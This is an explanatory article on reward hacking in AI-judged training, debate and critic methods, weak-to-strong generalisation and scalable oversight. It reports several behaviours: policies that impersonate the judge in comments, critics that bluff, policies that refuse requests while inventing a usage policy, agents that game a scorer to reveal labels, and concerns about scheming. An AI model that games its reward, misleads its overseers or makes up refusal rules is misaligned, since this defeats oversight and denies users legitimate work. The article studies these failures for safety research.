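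The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained Alice with the same judge and no critic, and also with rewards for verified answers.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training on verified answers.

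The critic made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy remained near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point difference between the peaks, because developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

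Some of the benefit may come from slower learning. The researchers used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and used only half of the training examples to improve Alice's solutions. They also pooled four debate runs with different word limits and prompts and compared them with three runs without a critic and a single run with verified answers.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. This judge did best when Alice could answer Bob's criticism. With this extra turn, her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy in the original debates with the stronger judge. But the arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with accusations in capital letters.

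Simpler remedies did not work. When the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, the policy exploited it even faster. Making Alice write numbered steps of limited length lowered her peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not train along with Alice was no better than no critic. However, when Gould and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, imitated training by selecting the best of many samples, they found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising it added little. So it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on training the critic.

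### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues had to limit Bob's criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher when Alice lost, and he rarely confirmed them late in training. Even with the limit, he sometimes complained about trivial ambiguities in a problem's wording.

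Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, see little problem with one-sided criticism. Developers would deploy only Alice's first answer, so Bob can argue against it whatever the facts, as long as this makes Alice more accurate. They worry more that a limit strict enough to prevent empty rhetoric may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

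Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, and their critics did exploit the judge. In a version with four turns, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then call it wrong in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions became more accurate. This is possible because the training compares several solutions to the same problem, so a correct one still has an advantage if the judge rejects it less often than a wrong one.

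Kenton and colleagues identify task difficulty as a key difference. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, so they appear to have made the task harder by restricting its reasoning. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that reports only real errors can win at most 10% of debates, and can win more only by bluffing. In the DeepMind experiment, about a third of Alice's answers were wrong at the start, so Bob could gain a lot by finding real errors.

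The models at DeepMind were also more capable, and the researchers penalised long criticisms. The word limits probably explain much of the difference, because the same failure appeared when the researchers removed them. Speaking last does not explain the difference, because Bob also spoke last in the main experiment. Adding word limits to Wells and colleagues' setup would be a useful test.

### Rewarding critics for accuracy

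Bob earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a right one. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead rewarded its critics for being accurate. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a program cannot check. Mathematicians gave a set of proofs scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then trained a critic to list the faults in each proof and predict its score. If the true score was *s* and the critic predicted *s*′, it earned

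$$1 - |s' - s|.$$

A critic could still give a bad proof the right score and justify it with invented faults. The researchers therefore used experts' ratings of the first critic's reports to train a second critic, which checked whether the faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the first critic's reward by the second one's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

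The critic's score then became the main reward for the model that wrote the proofs. The model also had to assess its own proof. Apart from a check on formatting, its reward was

$$0.76 \times (\text{proof score}) + 0.24 \times (\text{quality of the self-assessment}).$$

The model earns a reward of up to 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admits the failure, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. It earns the full reward of 1 for a sound proof that it assesses correctly. The model therefore earns more by admitting a mistake than by hiding it, and the most by correcting it.

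As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the critic. They generated many reports on each new proof and checked any reported faults. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported fault held up, it received full marks. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

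The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results are good evidence that the critic remained useful throughout training. But mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and the process began with scores they had given. The automatic labelling could also reinforce errors that the reports share. If no report mentions a certain kind of gap, the proof gets full marks and the next critic learns to overlook that gap too.

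### Warning signs and responses

The clearest warning sign is reward rising while accuracy on a gold-labeled sample stays flat or falls. Developers should never train on these labels. The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish real changes from chance. If two versions of a policy are each around 70% accurate and developers test them on separate samples of 500 answers, their measured accuracy can differ by nearly six percentage points by chance alone.

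A stronger AI model is not always a safe substitute for these labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model, trained policies with the small judges, and had the larger model score the results. When the judges scored without reasoning, the reward rose while the larger model's scores fell, so the check worked. When the judges reasoned first, the larger model also gave high scores, but some of these policies had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. A person reading a few of the outputs would probably have noticed. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a small model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

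Overall accuracy can hide a problem with one kind of task. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Among 750 training questions, a strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 right answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, although these questions had not appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly. Replacing the judge with a majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem.

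In contrast, when a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. Wrong rejections concentrated in one kind of task can therefore do more harm than wasting work. If the strict reviewer in the earlier trial run rejected nearly every patch to an old part of the software, the bug-fixing agent might learn to avoid that part. Developers can check for this by breaking down the results on their labelled sample by task type.

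Other signs are visible without labels. Outputs may grow longer or refer to the judge. The judge's replies may shrink, as they did from about 3,000 words to 500 in the DeepMind experiment without a critic. In a debate, one player may win nearly every time. Even if the players win equally often, both may be getting better at misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues also played earlier versions of Alice against later versions of Bob, and vice versa, to see whether each was still improving.

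If these signs appear, developers can return to an earlier version of the policy and correct the judge before continuing. Blocking one trick may only lead the policy to learn another. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a fixed rule and used their formula to predict which other trick would take over first. They were right three times, so developers could use such forecasts to decide what else to fix before resuming training. MONA can help with agents that work in many steps, but not when a single persuasive answer fools the judge.

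When people are the judges, developers can repeat the trial run with outputs from the trained policy. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading answers by examining the model's internal activity instead. Their method had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that emerged from RLHF.

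## Training for tasks that no available person can judge

A critic or a debate can help evaluators who would recognise a flaw once shown it, but for some work this is not enough. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, although they had no evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. An AI physicist trained on the approval of the best experts of 1880 would probably have learned to assume the aether too.

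*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses this example and calls such work *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. Vague criteria alone do little harm. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise buses reliably. When people's judgement is flawed, their approval no longer indicates that the work is right, so developers need another source for the training signal. They can train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, combine the partial knowledge of several experts, or correct for evaluators' false beliefs.

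### Training on easier tasks

*Easy-to-hard generalisation* means training on problems that people can judge and relying on the model to do well on harder ones. Research from 2024 made this look promising. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) recounts that models fine-tuned on easy problems often did about as well on hard problems in the same subject as models fine-tuned on hard ones. Another team found that reward models could generalise this way even when policies did not. If so, people could use a reward model trained on work they understand to judge work that is too hard for them.

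The 2025 paper's own results were less encouraging, showing only limited transfer from easy problems to hard ones. It measured how hard problems are for models, which can differ from how hard they are for people. Models can do badly at tasks that people find easy, such as counting. Developers would choose training tasks that people can judge, and a model may not generalise best from those tasks.

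*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested models separately on harder problems and unfamiliar ones, after training them on 802 easier instances of tasks such as planning. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning also improved results on harder instances of the same form, such as plans with five steps instead of three. But when a test presented the same procedure in a different form, training barely helped or made results worse. A ten-year research project probably differs from a one-week project in form as well as length, so success on longer versions of familiar tasks is weak evidence that a model could do the ten-year project.

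### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to study the problem with AI models alone. A weak model stands in for the human evaluator and labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the student ends up better than its teacher. Researchers measure it by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

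where the ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 is right 64.6% of the time.

That was the best score two researchers achieved in a week of tuning earlier methods, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested methods for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method scored 0.97.

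One of the agents' simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.75, shows how a student can outperform its teacher. It uses the strong model's internal representations to find similar examples, and favours examples whose labels match those of similar ones. This tends to remove the teacher's random mistakes, because their labels differ from those of similar examples, but not the mistakes the teacher makes every time. If reviewers always accept code that fails on old machines, similar examples share the same wrong label and the student learns it.

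How well the methods worked also depended on the task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made programming results worse. The team also tried one of the leading methods, and no others, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It produced no significant improvement. The researchers suspect that they drew out the model's existing knowledge too crudely.

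The figure of 0.97 is probably inflated as well. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data also served as practice data. Some agents changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The team disqualified the cases of cheating it detected. More fundamentally, nobody can calculate a PGR without correct labels, so for work that no one can judge, developers would have to choose a method because it worked on other tasks.

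### Experts who can only rule answers out

People who cannot recognise the right answer may still be able to reject some wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness has nothing to do with the heart without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

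One suggested application is finding the source of a bug. Suppose a program has four components, each with its own engineer, and an AI system says which component caused each of 1,000 bugs. For each bug, the company picks one engineer at random and asks whether their component caused it. About 250 times the engineer says yes, which identifies the faulty component. The other 750 or so times, the answer only rules out that engineer's component.

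If the system is right 70% of the time, it is right about 525 of those 750 bugs, and the engineers never rule out its answer. On the 225 it gets wrong, the engineer is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three innocent components, so the system's answer is among those ruled out about 75 times. The company sees only these 75 contradictions, but it knows that each one stands for three errors. In general, if there are *K* options and *q* is the share of answers that the experts did not rule out, the estimate of accuracy is

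$$\hat A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

Here *q* is 675/750, or 90%, so the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many samples, though the estimate from any one sample may be off.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one. To match the precision of *n* full answers, the company needs

$$n\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

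rejections, where *A* is the true accuracy. In the example, 386 rejections are worth 100 full answers. With 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time, it would take 7,100.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on a model that sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and medical abstracts into types of disease. The table shows the estimated accuracy and its typical error (one standard deviation).

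| Labels used | Financial reports | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 70.4% ± 1.0 |
| Rejections only, *K* − 1 for each full answer | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 68.8% ± 1.1 |
| Both, weighted by precision | 22.6% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to score candidates in an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and the medical abstracts.

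The experiments involved no real specialists. The researchers generated the rejections from known correct answers, so the results confirm the statistics but not the reliability of experts. Occasional mistakes would have a limited effect. If each engineer wrongly denied 5% of the faults in their own component, the estimate in the example would fall from 70% to about 67%. The method also requires a fixed list of options that covers every possibility. A bug caused by the interaction of two components belongs to neither engineer, and a research project does not come with a list of possible conclusions, one for each specialist.

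### Allowing for what evaluators believed

Evaluators' mistakes are less harmful if developers know what caused them. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that this approval still gives some accurate information about what the evaluators wanted. If developers knew that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could reward grasping.

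The theory describes behaviour by a list of features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. The evaluator's score depends on the features she believes are present:

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i,$$

where ε*ᵢ*(*o*) is how strongly she believes feature *i* is present in output *o*, and *Rᵢ* is how much she values it. Developers know the scores and the beliefs, and want to find the values.

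Suppose a reviewer values a working program at 3 and a security hole at −5. She gives program A a score of 3 because it works and she misses its security hole. If she never notices a hole in any program, her scores are consistent with any value for security holes, including a positive one, so developers might reward the AI system for writing insecure code. Now suppose she gives program B a score of −2 because it works but has a hole that she notices. Developers can infer from the difference between the two scores that she values a hole at −5. If they know that A also has a hole, they can correct its score to −2, even though she never revised it herself.

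The general condition, which Lang and Forré call *completeness*, holds if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believed she was seeing. Applying the same weights to her scores then gives the true value. Prior knowledge can make up for missing feedback. In another of their examples, developers learn a child's taste in stories from three ratings instead of four, because they already know that children value scary stories and moral lessons in exactly opposite ways.

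The method can correct a reviewer who misses some security holes, but not one who never recognises any, unless the developers know something else about her values. The developers also need to know which features matter to her, what she believed about each output and what the output really contained. Lang and Forré relax the first two requirements by allowing any model of her beliefs that is flexible enough to include the true one. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this. When a research project has a flaw that nobody can find, the hardest requirement to meet is knowing what the output really contained. Developers could assign the right value to the flaw only if something, perhaps the AI model itself, revealed it.

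### When the system is far ahead of its overseer

All these methods would have to keep working as AI systems improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how oversight holds up as the gap in ability between a model and its overseer widens, using four games in which one model tries to get past another that oversees it. The paper rates general ability on a scale like the one in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. It estimates that oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. These figures already allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, and they fall further for stronger systems. The games are much simpler than real oversight, so the downward trend is better evidence than the exact percentages.

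### The dispute over automating alignment research

Many AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of their *alignment research*, which is research on making later systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, imagine a series of AI generations, each helping to show that the next is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden aim. The research ends in an estimate of the risk that the next generation is scheming. They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

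Researchers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Researchers have to use indirect tests, such as honesty evaluations, and judge how well the results predict behavior in real use. Later experiments exposed physicists' mistake about the aether, but a mistake about whether an AI system is scheming could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone corrected the mistake.

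Researchers also have to combine results that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a system is scheming, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the remaining risk is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how AI models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The risk is then

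$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 5.1\%,$$

or about 50 times as high, although no single paper need contain an error.

Human researchers face these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make them worse. Training on approval leaves behind the errors reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more papers than people have time to read carefully. They may also make mistakes reviewers don't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it.

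Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing training methods solve this problem. Developers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design better ones. But the training may not help if the existing tests do not measure honesty, and nobody can confirm that the model designs better tests without being able to judge them. Amplification and debate split a question into parts, but some parts would still need judgements on which experts disagree. These methods also lack a satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors may be correlated.

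Jan Leike of Anthropic is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people only have to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. They do not have to align a superintelligence themselves, and they will still be able to read and understand the AI researcher's work. He adds that many research problems, including weak-to-strong generalisation, already have measurable results, and that decisions requiring good taste take up little of researchers' time. But he reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025.

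The best evidence for his view comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, out of small models. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to larger models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried more than 150 methods for most of the failures. A monitoring system caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' runs, and the team excluded those runs.

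Chen and colleagues note that this work is comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a method works. The study therefore supports Leike's position on failures that researchers can already measure. It doesn't address Bowkis and colleagues' concern about how people decide whether the measurements together show that a system is safe.

Supporters of automation have suggested ways to get from work that people can judge well to work that they judge less well. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), expects that people can evaluate experimental alignment research about as well as ordinary science, but conceptual research much less well. He would use automated experimenters to help automate the conceptual part. Anthropic suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, developers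 could use those methods to train AI on fuzzier skills, such as planning a research project. The disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that such methods do not transfer automatically.

Joshua Clymer makes a more direct case for trusting generalisation in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* (2025). He proposes grading agents on how they reason, for instance whether they respond properly to evidence and notice important uncertainties. The agents would work on questions about which graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Graders would need to recognise good ways of improving one's beliefs, but would not need to know the right answers. Clymer accepts that an agent could learn to make its reasoning look good rather than to reason well. His plan works only if the agents are mostly earnest to begin with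 and stay that way as their work gets harder, which he leaves to other research to establish. A commenter added that an agent might notice when people can check its work, and that hiding this from it could mean withholding knowledge it needs for research.

Current models are still poor at judging research proposals, a skill that such research requires. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60% on 92 pairs, which is only just distinguishable from guessing. The other models did no better than chance, and the estimate for human researchers was 77%.

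Leike suggests collecting training data on research taste, but *TASTE* shows how hard that is. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they felt strongly confident about after discussing them with a colleague. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by further limiting the data to pairs with a clear difference in score. A model trained on such data may learn to tell very good proposals from poor ones, but the data only records what researchers liked and doesn't show which projects later succeeded.

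Clymer and his critics at the AI Security Institute propose similar tests. Clymer would withhold everything written after 2020 from a model's training and see whether agents discover the main results of the following years. Bowkis and colleagues would use finished research projects too recent for a model to have learned about. They would also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. These tests could show whether good judgement carries over to planted errors or to questions that experts have since settled, but they cannot test for a mistake that the whole field still shares, as physicists once shared a belief in the aether.
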